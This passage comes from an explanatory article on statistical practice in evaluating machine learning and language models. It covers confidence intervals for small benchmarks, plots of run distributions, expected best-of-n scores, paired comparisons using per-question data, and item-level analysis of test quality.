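A common alternative is to average each question's results, then divide the standard deviation of those averages by the square root of the number of questions. NIST finds that this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population of questions, but intervals that are too wide for accuracy on the benchmark itself. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind NIST's notice, proposes a generalized linear mixed model instead,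 which estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability. This method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions about the data.

### Intervals on small benchmarks

Even a researcher who has chosen the right source of uncertainty may use an unsuitable formula. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that the usual interval is too narrow for small language model benchmarks. It rests on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent values is approximately normally distributed. For N questions and an observed accuracy p, the interval is

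p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / N).

Bowyer and colleagues accept this formula for benchmarks with thousands of questions. But difficult questions are expensive to write, and many recent benchmarks are small. Their examples include the AIME mathematics competition, with 15 problems, and MLE-bench, with 75 machine learning competitions. FrontierMath has about 300 problems, but they fall into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

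If a model answers all 20 questions on a benchmark correctly, then p = 1 and the interval has zero width, as if the model could never make a mistake. With 19 correct answers, the interval runs from 85.4% to 104.6%. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems in real results from a 20-question test of tool use. A model with a true accuracy of 95% will answer all 20 questions correctly 36% of the time, and the zero-width interval then misses the true value.

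To measure how often intervals miss the true accuracy, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each one, they simulated 200 tests of each length (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the answers, also fell short of 95%. Both types did worse on smaller tests.

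For a single accuracy, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every possible true accuracy θ for which

|p − θ| ≤ 1.96 √(θ(1 − θ) / N).

The Wilson interval has θ instead of p under the square root, so it keeps some width even when every answer is correct. For 19 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 76.4% to 99.1%, and for 20 out of 20, from 83.9% to 100%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains that the interval's midpoint is the accuracy you would get after adding about four imaginary answers, half of them correct. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of how language models intervene to protect people, uses the Wilson interval because it keeps some width even when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. A behaviour that never appeared in 30 trials gets an interval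 from 0% to 11.4%.

The other replacement is a Bayesian interval. It starts with a prior that treats all accuracies from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, then updates that prior with the results. After c correct and w wrong answers, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + c, 1 + w), and the interval is its middle 95%. For 20 correct answers and no wrong ones, the interval runs from 83.9% to 99.9%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer this approach for harder cases, such as F1 scores or groups of questions about the same passage, because it is easier to extend.

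The simulations favour the Bayesian method somewhat, because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. An interval with the correct prior has the right average coverage by construction. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated models that mostly do well or mostly do badly, and the Bayesian coverage generally stayed at or above that of the usual intervals. The Wilson interval needs no prior, so its good results are more persuasive.

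At 100 questions, the difference between 92.5% and 95% coverage is modest, equivalent to an interval about 9% too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the usual formula is often adequate when its conditions hold, but argue that nobody can easily tell in advance how many questions are enough and that the alternatives are just as easy to use.

Anglin's simulations, with 10 to 250 examples, support them on the main point, since the usual formula and the simplest bootstrap were the least accurate methods. Anglin also shows that the gap between the usual interval and the Wilson interval shrinks with more examples. For a recall of 88% on 30 examples, the usual interval is 76.3% to 99.6% and the Wilson interval is 71.9% to 95.5%. On 300 examples, the two differ by half a percentage point at each end.

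Arawjo (2026) replies more directly in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, using simulated tests with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval for a single accuracy and warns against bootstrap intervals at these sizes, but disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about comparing two models on the same questions. For these comparisons, an adjusted version of the usual formula, published by Bonett and Price in 2012, had better worst-case coverage and control of false positives than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method, which deteriorated beyond about 125 questions.

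A better formula does not help if the results are not independent. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), language models played games repeatedly, and trials in the same condition shared a prompt and a game history. Resampling whole groups of trials gave intervals that were typically 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals. A reader who has only the accuracy and the number of trials cannot correct for this.

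### What a reader can recompute

With the mean, the standard deviation and the number of runs, a reader can still do several useful calculations. The three kinds of "±" convert into one another, since s = SE × √n. The reader can also compare two methods with Welch's t-test, which does not assume that their standard deviations are equal:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁² / n₁ + s₂² / n₂).

For A and B the difference is 0 and the denominator is 2.39. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −5.0 to +5.0, so after ten runs of each, either method could still be several points better on average. *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* gives a rule of thumb that agrees with this. Two independent means differ significantly if they are more than about three standard errors apart, provided each comes from at least ten measurements and the standard errors are similar. For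 A and B, three standard errors is 5.1 points. The test works best when scores are roughly normal, which B's are not.

Readers also need the number of runs to judge whether a difference between two means could be due to chance. Motulsky compares means of 10 and 12, both with a standard deviation of 5. If the true means were equal, a difference at least this large would arise 65% of the time with three measurements in each group, but only one time in a million with 300 in each group.

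A reader can also combine experiments. Suppose another laboratory trains method A five times under the same conditions and reports a mean of 83 and a standard deviation of 4. The mean of all fifteen runs is (10 × 80 + 5 × 83) / 15 = 81. To find the combined standard deviation, the reader adds the squared differences between the runs and their own group's mean (258 and 64) to the squared differences between the group means and 81, counted once per run (10 × 1² and 5 × 2²). The total is 352, so the combined standard deviation is √(352 / 14) = 5.0.

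A reader can't recover the median from the mean and standard deviation, which show only that it lies within about 5 points of the mean. The median is 80 for A and 81.5 for B. The reader also can't tell how bad the worst runs were, which scored 72 for A and 65 for B, or how good the best of several runs is likely to be. If the scores were normally distributed, the best of ten runs would average about 88 for both methods. The best run actually scored 88 for A but only 83 for B.

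Finally, two systems' means and standard deviations do not show whether the systems succeed on the same test items. The uncertainty of a paired comparison, which uses the difference on each item, depends on how strongly the two systems' results are correlated across items.

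## Which plots and statistics show the whole distribution?

Methods A and B have the same mean and standard deviation, but almost any plot of their individual runs shows how they differ. The choice of plot depends on the number of runs, because more elaborate plots need more data.

### Every run as a dot

The simplest display is the list of scores. Ten two-digit numbers fit on one line of a paper, and readers can compute any statistic from them. A strip plot draws each run as a dot along a scale and moves tied dots sideways so that they don't cover each other. A's dots would spread from 72 to 88, while nine of B's would cluster between 80 and 83, with the tenth at 65.

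Weissgerber, Savic and colleagues (2017), in *Data visualization, bar naked*, recommend dots for groups of ten or fewer values, because a summary means little for so few. They were writing for biomedical researchers, who often draw a bar up to the mean with an error bar on top. The axis usually starts at zero and stops just above the error bar. If the error bar showed the standard error, A's would end at 81.7, so the chart might have no room for the runs at 85, 86 and 88. *Beyond Bar and Line Graphs*, a review of physiology papers, adds that dots let readers notice when data grossly violate a statistical test's assumptions, as B's failed run violates those of a t-test.

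There are few ways to misread a strip plot. With hundreds of runs, the dots overlap and hide how many there are, and with ten runs, a reader may mistake accidental gaps, such as the one between 82 and 85 in A, for gaps in the underlying distribution.

### The cumulative distribution

The empirical cumulative distribution gives, for every score x, the share of runs that scored x or less:

F̂(x) = (number of runs with a score of at most x) / n.

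The graph of the empirical cumulative distribution function of n runs is a staircase that climbs by 1/n at each run's result. It requires no choice of bins or smoothing, so two people who plot the same runs get the same picture. Quantiles are easy to read from the graph. The median, for example, is the value where the staircase passes a height of 0.5.

At a score of 80, A's staircase has reached 0.6 and B's only 0.2. A has the larger share of runs at or below each score from 74 up to 82, which is bad for A, and B has the larger share from 82 up to 88. Because the staircases cross, neither method stochastically dominates the other. A method dominates if its staircase never rises above the other's and is lower somewhere, which makes the method at least as good at every quantile.

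Peaks are hard to see in this plot. A cluster of runs appears as a steep stretch and a gap as a flat one, and readers used to histograms can easily overlook both.

### Box plots and violin plots

A box plot reduces the runs to a few numbers. The box extends from the 25% to the 75% quantile, with a line at the median. Outliers, identified by the same rule that Coakley and Gundersen used, usually appear as separate dots, and whiskers extend to the lowest and highest of the remaining runs. A's box extends from 75.75 to 84.25, with whiskers at 72 and 88. B's box extends only from 81 to 82, with whiskers at 80 and 83 and a dot at 65. The box plot summarizes both methods well.

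A box plot can hide two peaks in the results. For example, nine runs at 60, 65, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100 have the same median, quartiles and extremes as nine runs at 60, 70, 70, 70, 80, 90, 90, 90 and 100. Their box plots are identical, even though the first set is evenly spread and the second forms two clusters. *When One Shape Does Not Fit All*, an essay on graphs in psychology, describes two conditions whose means and standard errors nearly matched. A box plot showed that one condition varied more, but only a histogram showed that it had two peaks.

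A violin plot replaces the box with a smooth outline. The software places a small bell curve on each run, adds up the curves and mirrors the total, so that the violin is widest where runs are most common. The height of the total at score x is

f̂(x) = (1 / nh) Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h),

where K is the standard bell curve and h, the bandwidth, sets how wide each small curve is. A large bandwidth merges separate peaks, and a small one turns every run into a peak of its own.

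Most authors use their software's default bandwidth. According to *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* (Thrun, Gehlert and Ultsch, 2020), the Python package seaborn defaults to Scott's rule, which sets h to the standard deviation divided by n^(1/5). For both A and B this gives 5.35 / 1.58 = 3.4 points. B's nine good runs all lie within 3 points of one another, but the violin makes them look much more spread out because the failed run inflates the standard deviation and therefore the bandwidth. Nearly a third of the violin's area lies above 83, where B has no runs.

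*Sea stack plots* describes the same fault in ecological data, where a smoothed outline suggested observations in a range that had none. Smoothing also made one of two groups of 50 observations look considerably larger than the other. Plotting the individual runs as well partly solves the problem. *Raincloud plots* proposes half a violin with a box plot and the individual points beside it, so readers can check the outline against the data.

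### The histogram

With bins of five points, the histograms of A and B have these counts.

| Accuracy | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 65–69 | 0 | 1 |
| 70–74 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–79 | 2 | 0 |
| 80–84 | 3 | 9 |
| 85–89 | 3 | 0 |

The tall bar for nine of B's runs stands out, and so does its failed run, which is separate from the others whichever bins the researcher uses. A's scores seem to become more common towards the high end, but this depends on the choice of bins. Moving every edge down by two points, so that the bins are 68–72, 73–77 and so on, changes A's counts to 1, 2, 4, 2 and 1, a symmetrical hill. Bins two points wide, starting at 72, give 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which could look like two low peaks. Ten runs are too few to choose between these shapes.

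Larger samples do not remove the problem entirely. Thrun and colleagues drew 1,000 points from a uniform distribution, in which all values in a range are equally likely, and plotted them with default settings. The histogram suggested several peaks, although a statistical test found no evidence of more than one. The violin plot sloped away at the ends, where it should have been flat. They were promoting a plot of their own, and adjusting the settings could have improved the others, but many authors never change the defaults. Authors who use a histogram should therefore state the bin width and try at least one other.

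### Statistics that disagree about A and B

Plots take up space, so a table of twenty methods needs numbers instead. Several statistics separate A from B, but which method looks better depends on the statistic used.

| Statistic | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 80 | 81.5 |
| Interquartile mean | 80 | 81.5 |
| Worst run | 72 | 65 |
| Expected best of five | 86.5 | 82.8 |
| Chance that a random run beats one of the other method | 0.435 | 0.565 |

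The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the runs. A quarter of ten is 2.5, which is rounded down, so two runs are cut from each end. For B this leaves 81, 81, 81, 82, 82 and 82, which average 81.5. Unlike the median, the interquartile mean uses the values of all the scores it keeps, so it varies less from one set of runs to the next. But failures among the runs it cuts don't affect it. B's interquartile mean would still be 81.5 if the run at 80 had also failed.

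Showing the whole distribution matters in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports rare but catastrophic failures of DQN, a standard method, in nearly every task tested. In a simulated moon landing, some trained programs flew away. The paper accepts the interquartile mean as useful but warns against choosing it just to get by with fewer runs.

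In the last row of the table, B's value is the share of the 100 pairings of A's and B's runs that B wins, with each of the 5 ties counted as half a win. This gives (54 + 2.5) / 100 = 0.565. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, call this the probability of improvement and average it over all the tasks in a benchmark. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, they found that several published improvements had a probability of improvement of only 50 to 70%. The measure ignores the size of a win, so a method that is always slightly better scores 1. The estimate is also uncertain when there are few runs. For B, a 95% interval extends from roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

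### The expected best of n runs

A team that can train several times and keep the best model cares about the top of the distribution. Many papers report the best run, but Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, point out that its score depends on the number of runs. They trained a reading comprehension model 197 times with randomly chosen settings. The model that did best on validation data had an expected test accuracy of 61.3% with one run, 63.3% with five and 63.5% with twenty, so a laboratory with more computers would report a better score for the same method.

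To compare methods that were run different numbers of times, a paper can report the score that the best of n runs would have on average, using the same n for every method.

The calculation starts from the true cumulative distribution F. The best of n independent runs scores at most x only if all n do, which has probability F(x)ⁿ. Researchers don't know F, but they can work from the m runs they have. Sort these as x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₘ and consider every possible choice of n of them. There are C(m, n) such choices, where C(m, n) is the number of ways to pick n things from m. Run xⱼ is the best of a choice when the other n − 1 runs all come from the j − 1 runs ranked below it, so it is the best in C(j − 1, n − 1) choices. The average is therefore

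best of n = Σ xⱼ C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(m, n).

With ten runs and n = 5 there are 252 choices. The top run is the best in 126 of them, the second in 70, and the next four in 35, 15, 5 and 1. For A this gives

(126 × 88 + 70 × 86 + 35 × 85 + 15 × 82 + 5 × 80 + 1 × 80) / 252 = 86.5,

and for B it gives 82.8. A is already ahead for a user who trains only twice, by 83.2 to 82.1.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) derived this version in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* to correct an older formula, which Bajgar and colleagues had used. The older formula gives xⱼ the weight (j/m)ⁿ − ((j − 1)/m)ⁿ, as if the n runs were drawn from the list with replacement. The same run can then be drawn more than once, so the result is too low on average. The older formula gives 85.8 for A and 82.6 for B.

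Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, defend the older formula. In simulations with 30 runs, it was closer to the true value on average because it varied less from sample to sample. It also led to fewer mistakes when they used it to choose between two text classifiers. But they tested those choices only with n equal to m, the number of runs, where the newer formula returns the highest score. When n is much smaller than m, the two formulas nearly agree, so either is fine if there are plenty of runs and the paper names the formula.

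Teams usually choose the best model by its validation score, so Bajgar and colleagues rank the runs by that score but average their test scores. If both scores are normally distributed, the result is

μ + ρσcₙ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the test scores, ρ is the correlation between validation and test scores, and cₙ is 1.163 for five runs and 1.539 for ten. With a perfect correlation and a standard deviation of 5.35, picking the best of five would gain 6.2 points. With a correlation of 0.1 it would gain only 0.6. When Bajgar and colleagues kept the settings fixed and changed only the seed, the rank correlations for two models were 0.10 and 0.18, within the range that Reimers and Gurevych found. When they also varied the settings of the reading model, the correlation rose to 0.83. For B, with its lopsided scores, the formula gives 86.2 at a perfect correlation,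 which is 3.4 points too high.

Agarwal and colleagues object to reporting the maximum at all. They argue that training n times and keeping the best is a different procedure from training once, and that one maximum is a single run of that procedure. Averaging over all choices of n runs partly addresses this, but the choices share runs, and half the weight in A's estimate falls on the single run at 88. Tang and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were unreliable here too. With 50 runs and n = 20, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) provides confidence bands for the whole curve of results against n, and these bands keep their stated coverage in small samples, whatever the distribution.

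### Performance profiles and the bootstrap

A benchmark with dozens of tasks would need dozens of histograms. Agarwal and colleagues faced this problem with Atari 100k, which tests how well a method learns each of 26 video games from two to three hours of play. Most papers had used only three or five runs per game. They reported the median over games of each game's mean score, rescaled so that random play was 0 and an average human was 1.

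Agarwal and colleagues trained five methods 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew small sets of these runs to see what a typical paper might have found. The medians varied so much that some published values were far too high or too low. Two of the methods were DER and OTR, and DER was probably better, although OTR had the higher published score. For SPR, another of the five, using 5 runs instead of 100 shifted the expected median by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead over a rival. The CURL paper reported the best of ten evaluations made during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way, it scored far above CURL.

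They proposed showing all the runs at once in a performance profile. For T tasks with R runs each, the profile at a score τ is

F̂(τ) = (1 / TR) × (number of runs, over all tasks, with a score above τ).

A performance profile plots the share of runs that score above each threshold τ, which is one minus the cumulative distribution, so higher is better. On Atari, the height of the curve at τ = 1 is the share of runs that beat an average human. The curve crosses 0.5 at the median score, and if no score is negative, the area under it is the mean. On a larger Atari benchmark with 55 games, the profiles of two methods crossed at about twice the human score. IQN had a larger share of runs above thresholds higher than that, while Rainbow had a larger share above lower thresholds, a difference that a single average would not show.

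A profile does not separate variation between tasks from variation between runs. Over many runs, a method that always masters the same half of the games has the same profile as one with a 50% chance of mastering each game in any run. Readers need the results for each game to see which ones a method fails on.

Agarwal and colleagues use the stratified bootstrap to show uncertainty. For each task, they draw R runs at random, with replacement, from the R recorded ones, then calculate the statistic from all the tasks together. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as a 95% confidence interval. Drawing separately for each task keeps every task in every sample.

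The bootstrap doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it treats the recorded runs as the whole distribution. For B on its own, 35% of the resamples would omit the failed run and 26% would include it at least twice, so the interval would reflect the risk of failure. If none of B's ten runs had failed, no resample could include a failure, and the interval would be far too narrow.

Pooling many tasks gives reliable confidence intervals with fewer runs per task. On Atari 100k, intervals for the interquartile mean over all games were reliable with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. For the mean of a single game, many intervals still fell short of 95% coverage with 30 runs. All these intervals treat the games as fixed. When Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the games, to estimate how a method might do on other games, the intervals became much wider.

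Later work uses these tools. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022), for example, reports interquartile means and performance profiles with stratified bootstrap intervals. In *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research*, Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues (2025) advise researchers who study how to select and tune algorithms to plot distributions instead of aggregates and to report several statistics, such as the median, quartiles and extremes. If full distributions would clutter a graph, such as a plot of scores over time, they suggest adding lines for the 5% and 95% quantiles. They recommend box plots and violin plots, but dots are safer with ten runs or fewer.

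### How many runs a shape needs

If a method fails in a share p of its runs, then n runs miss the failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Failure rate | Missed by 3 runs | Missed by 5 runs | Missed by 10 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 51% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 1 in 10 | 73% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 1 in 20 | 86% | 77% | 60% | 59 |

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives a real case from the last row. DQN did very badly in about 5% of its runs on a small navigation task. In one set of ten runs that included no failures, four confidence intervals for the mean all missed the true value. An interval with weaker assumptions contained it, but was so wide that detecting a difference from another method took up to 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the bootstrap. According to the guide, about 20 runs were enough to show the variation in this example.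 That seems optimistic as a general rule, because a set of 20 runs would include no such failures 36% of the time.

A single observed failure gives only a rough estimate of how common failures are. B failed in one of ten runs, and the Wilson interval for its failure rate extends from 2% to 40%.

The guide also recommends tolerance intervals, which show where most individual runs will fall. A typical one contains 90% of all future runs with 95% confidence. If we assume nothing about the shape of the distribution, we need at least 46 runs for the range from the worst to the best run to meet this standard. With ten runs, the confidence is 26%.

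Two peaks are easier to see the farther apart they are. Five runs at 50 and five at 90 are obvious in a strip plot. But when Thrun and colleagues mixed two bell curves in equal parts, a standard test with 31,000 points reliably detected the second peak only when the centres were about 2.4 standard deviations apart. Peaks of unequal size are also hard to find. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ran DQN 250 times per setting and found two peaks or long tails in many of the distributions. According to the paper, a researcher using three seeds would most likely report the average of the good runs and miss that the method was unstable.

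Comparing two means takes fewer runs if the difference is large. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to calculate the number needed. With A's standard deviation, a t-test needs about 19 runs of each method for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. Colas and colleagues warn that such calculations can be wrong when the scores violate the test's assumptions.

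### When a team can afford only three runs

Three runs are too few to show the shape of a distribution, and a box or violin plot of them would misleadingly suggest otherwise. It is best to report all three scores. "78, 80, 85" takes no more room than "81 ± 3.6", and readers can calculate the mean and standard deviation from it.

A bootstrap interval for the mean adds no information to the three scores. One resample in 27 consists of the lowest run three times, and another one in 27 consists of the highest run three times. Each share is more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end, so the "95%" interval is the range from the lowest score to the highest. If the distribution is symmetrical, this range misses the true mean a quarter of the time, because all three runs fall on the same side of it. The Student's t interval is more accurate if the scores are roughly normal, and for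 these three runs it extends from 72 to 90.

The paper should also report whether the three runs were the only ones or the best three of more, and what changed between them. If there are many tasks, it can pool the runs in a performance profile and list the individual scores in an appendix. It should not claim that the method is stable, because a method that fails one run in ten will still produce three good runs in a row 73% of the time.

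## What can readers do with released per-run and per-item data?

Suppose a paper reports that two language models answered the same 1,000 questions with accuracies of 82% and 80%. These averages do not show whether the models got the same questions right. If the researchers also release each model's result on every question, a reader can count the questions that only one model got right. The table shows two of the many ways the models' results could overlap.

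| | 40 disagreements | 308 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 790 | 656 |
| Only the first model right | 30 | 164 |
| Only the second model right | 10 | 144 |
| Both models wrong | 170 | 36 |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.63 points | 1.75 points |
| Lead divided by its standard error | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 95% interval for the lead | 0.8 to 3.2 points | −1.4 to 5.4 points |

The first model leads by 20 questions in both columns. When the models disagree on 40 questions, it wins 30 of them, which would rarely happen by luck. When they disagree on 308, it wins 164 and loses 144, and that lead could easily have been reversed on a new set of questions.

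### How the paired comparison works

Give each question a difference of 1 if only the first model got it right, −1 if only the second did, and 0 otherwise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of questions. If b questions go to the first model alone and c to the second alone, out of n, this is very nearly

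SE = √(((b + c) / n − ((b − c) / n)²) / n).

With 40 disagreements, the standard error is √((0.04 − 0.0004) / 1000) = 0.0063, or 0.63 points.

A reader who has only the averages must treat the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. The standard error of the difference is then √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is 1.75 points in both cases. This matches the right-hand column because its counts are what we would expect if the two models' successes were unrelated, with the first right and the second wrong on 0.82 × 0.20 = 16.4% of the questions. In the left-hand case, this reader would wrongly conclude that a solid lead might be luck.

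McNemar's test is a common alternative that uses only the disagreements. Its statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), which is 10 in the first case (p = 0.002) and 1.3 in the second (p = 0.25). *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows that a real difference is easier to detect when the models agree more often. An 80% chance of detecting a two-point lead requires about 780 questions if the models disagree on 4% of them, but about 6,000 if they disagree on 30.8%.

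All of this requires the other system's predictions. *Native Language Identification using Stacked Generalization* (2017), a study of programs that guess a writer's first language, notes that most researchers in the field did not share their predictions, which was an obstacle to using McNemar's test even though the field had a common test set.

Miller suggests that papers also print the correlation r between two models' scores across questions. A reader can then calculate

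SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂).

The correlation is 0.87 in the left-hand column and 0 in the right-hand one. Reporting the correlation works well for two models, but a table of 20 models would need 190 correlations, and none of them would help someone who wanted to add another model.

### What paired comparisons show in practice

Real pairs of models usually fall between the two columns. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error is close to the standard error of one model's accuracy. At 82% accuracy on 1,000 questions, this is 1.2 points, so a two-point lead would typically be 1.6 standard errors. Readers can use this rule when they have only averages, but some pairs depart from it, and readers need per-question results to identify them.

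Pairing also makes repeated runs more useful. In the programming study by Zhou and colleagues, repetition did little to narrow the uncertainty of a single model's score, because most of that uncertainty came from differences between problems. When two similar models answer the same problems, much of this variation cancels, and most of what remains is often randomness in their answers, which repeated runs can average out. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the scores of a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing or averaging over many answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

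*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reanalyzes predictions that the MMLU-Pro team released for all 12,032 questions in its multiple-choice benchmark. It compares six small models on a sample of 1,497 questions, where their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Pairing the models' results by question reduced the standard error of a difference in accuracy from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but 5 of the 15 differences between models were significant with or without pairing.

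Correcting for the number of comparisons mattered more. Each of the fifteen tests at the 5% level could produce a false positive, so Mandujano Reyes also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by 15. Only three pairs remained significant. One of these narrowly missed the threshold under a different but equally defensible analysis, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a limit of 0.0033. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) warns that leaderboards without standard errors or intervals present every such difference as meaningful.

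Standard errors need another adjustment when questions are related. DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong at once. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of one model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Readers can make the same adjustment only if the released data show which questions share a passage.

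### New measures from old results

Readers may also care about different errors than the researchers did. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) examines language models that screen articles for systematic reviews, which aim to find all the research on a question. Each model selects which articles to keep based on their titles and abstracts. Very few articles are relevant, and if the model wrongly rejects one, the review may never include it, while wrongly keeping one only adds to a person's reading time.

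Accuracy is a poor guide here. In one benchmark, the model gemma:7b rejected all 4,496 articles, including the 172 relevant ones, and scored 96.2%. Madeyski and colleagues could show this because the benchmark's creators had published full confusion matrices. A confusion matrix gives four counts: relevant articles kept (TP, true positives), irrelevant ones kept (FP, false positives), relevant ones rejected (FN, false negatives) and irrelevant ones rejected (TN, true negatives). From these, anyone can calculate the Matthews correlation coefficient,

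MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

which is about 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect decisions. Madeyski and colleagues also propose a weighted version that counts each relevant article ten times.

Both measures have been applied to SESR-Eval, a data set of nine models' decisions on articles from 24 software engineering reviews. In one review, where 515 of the 9,695 articles were relevant, a different model scored best on each measure.

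| Model | FP | FN | Relevant articles lost | Accuracy | MCC | Weighted MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 213 | 326 | 63.3% | 94.4% | 0.387 | 0.466 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 331 | 226 | 43.9% | 94.3% | 0.481 | 0.604 |
| GPT-4o | 1,743 | 30 | 5.8% | 81.7% | 0.401 | 0.724 |

The best model by MCC differed from the best by weighted MCC in 12 of the 22 reviews where the comparison was possible. Madeyski and colleagues concede that they have no independent justification for a weight of ten, but readers who have the counts can choose their own. Suppose missing a relevant article is as bad as reading w irrelevant ones, so the total loss is FP + w × FN. Of these three models, GPT-4.1 mini then has the lowest loss for any w between about 1.2 and 7.2, and GPT-4o has the lowest above that.

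The counts also showed that two of the 24 reviews contained only relevant articles, so any model that kept at least one article had a precision of 100% on those reviews. Including them inflated the average precision by 0.05.

However, a confusion matrix only summarizes a model's decisions, so it can't show whether two models miss the same articles. A team that wants to combine the models needs their decisions on individual articles to check this.

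### Testing the test

Readers can use per-item results from many models to examine the test items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, a public repository of language models' answers to individual test items, and uses it to calculate two standard measures from educational testing. The difficulty index is the share of the maximum score that models achieve on an item, so a high value means an easy item. Discrimination is the correlation, across models, between the score on one item and the total score on the other items.

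An item with high discrimination separates strong models from weak ones. Near-zero or negative discrimination can mean that the answer key is wrong, the wording is ambiguous or the item tests something else. One item of MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, had a discrimination of 0.84. Two others had near-zero or negative discrimination, and some models with high total scores did worse on them than weaker models.

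The analysis of MMLU-Pro covered 1,000 items and 72 models released after June 2024. At least 373 of the items had a difficulty index of 0.8 or more, so they contribute little to a comparison of recent models. MMLU-Pro had a smaller share of items with low discrimination than MMLU, as its designers intended. But the MMLU results came from 66 older models, so the gap may be partly due to the choice of models.

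These measures are best used to choose items for people to check. With 72 models, an item with no true discrimination would often show a correlation of 0.1 in either direction by chance. The models are also not independent, because many share training data or a developer. In a sensitivity check with 122 models, the estimates changed little when the researchers left out any one developer's models.

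The results for bAbI Task 15, a test of simple deduction, are more striking. A typical item lists which animals are afraid of which (sheep and wolves are afraid of mice, mice are afraid of wolves, and so on) and includes the fact that Emily is a wolf. The task is to deduce what Emily is afraid of. The researchers used factor analysis to find items that the same models tend to get right or wrong, then sorted the items into three clusters.

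| Items whose correct answer is | Cat | Mouse | Wolf | Sheep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | 221 | 225 | 6 | 0 |
| Second cluster | 3 | 0 | 326 | 0 |
| Third cluster | 0 | 0 | 0 | 240 |

The clusters follow the correct answers almost perfectly, a pattern that average accuracy would not reveal. If the task measured only deduction, the correct answer should make little difference to which models succeed. A likely explanation is that some models tend to name a particular animal, such as a wolf, because people commonly fear wolves. A model that always answered "wolf" would get about a third of these items right without any deduction.

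Item response theory goes a step further and estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of models together. In its simplest form, the probability that a model with ability θ gets an item of difficulty b right is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) fitted this formula to three benchmarks. The puzzles in Wordle Arena, a word-guessing game, were generally harder than the science questions in GPQA Diamond and varied more in difficulty. The paper suggests that GPQA may soon become too easy, while Wordle Arena will probably stay challenging for longer. But 69 models had answered GPQA and 46 had played Wordle Arena, so the two difficulty scales may not match exactly.

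### Finding out why a rerun gives a different score

Every Eval Ever is a shared format and public repository for evaluation results. To test it, Batzner and colleagues repeated part of HELM, a large set of language model benchmarks whose Stanford maintainers publish individual outputs. They ran three models on fourteen benchmarks and compared each item's score with the official one.

They matched items using a hash, a short code that a program computes from the prompt and the correct answer. The code changes if either text changes. Of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, 39 matched. The other three all involved Entity-Matching, a benchmark that asks whether two product descriptions refer to the same product.

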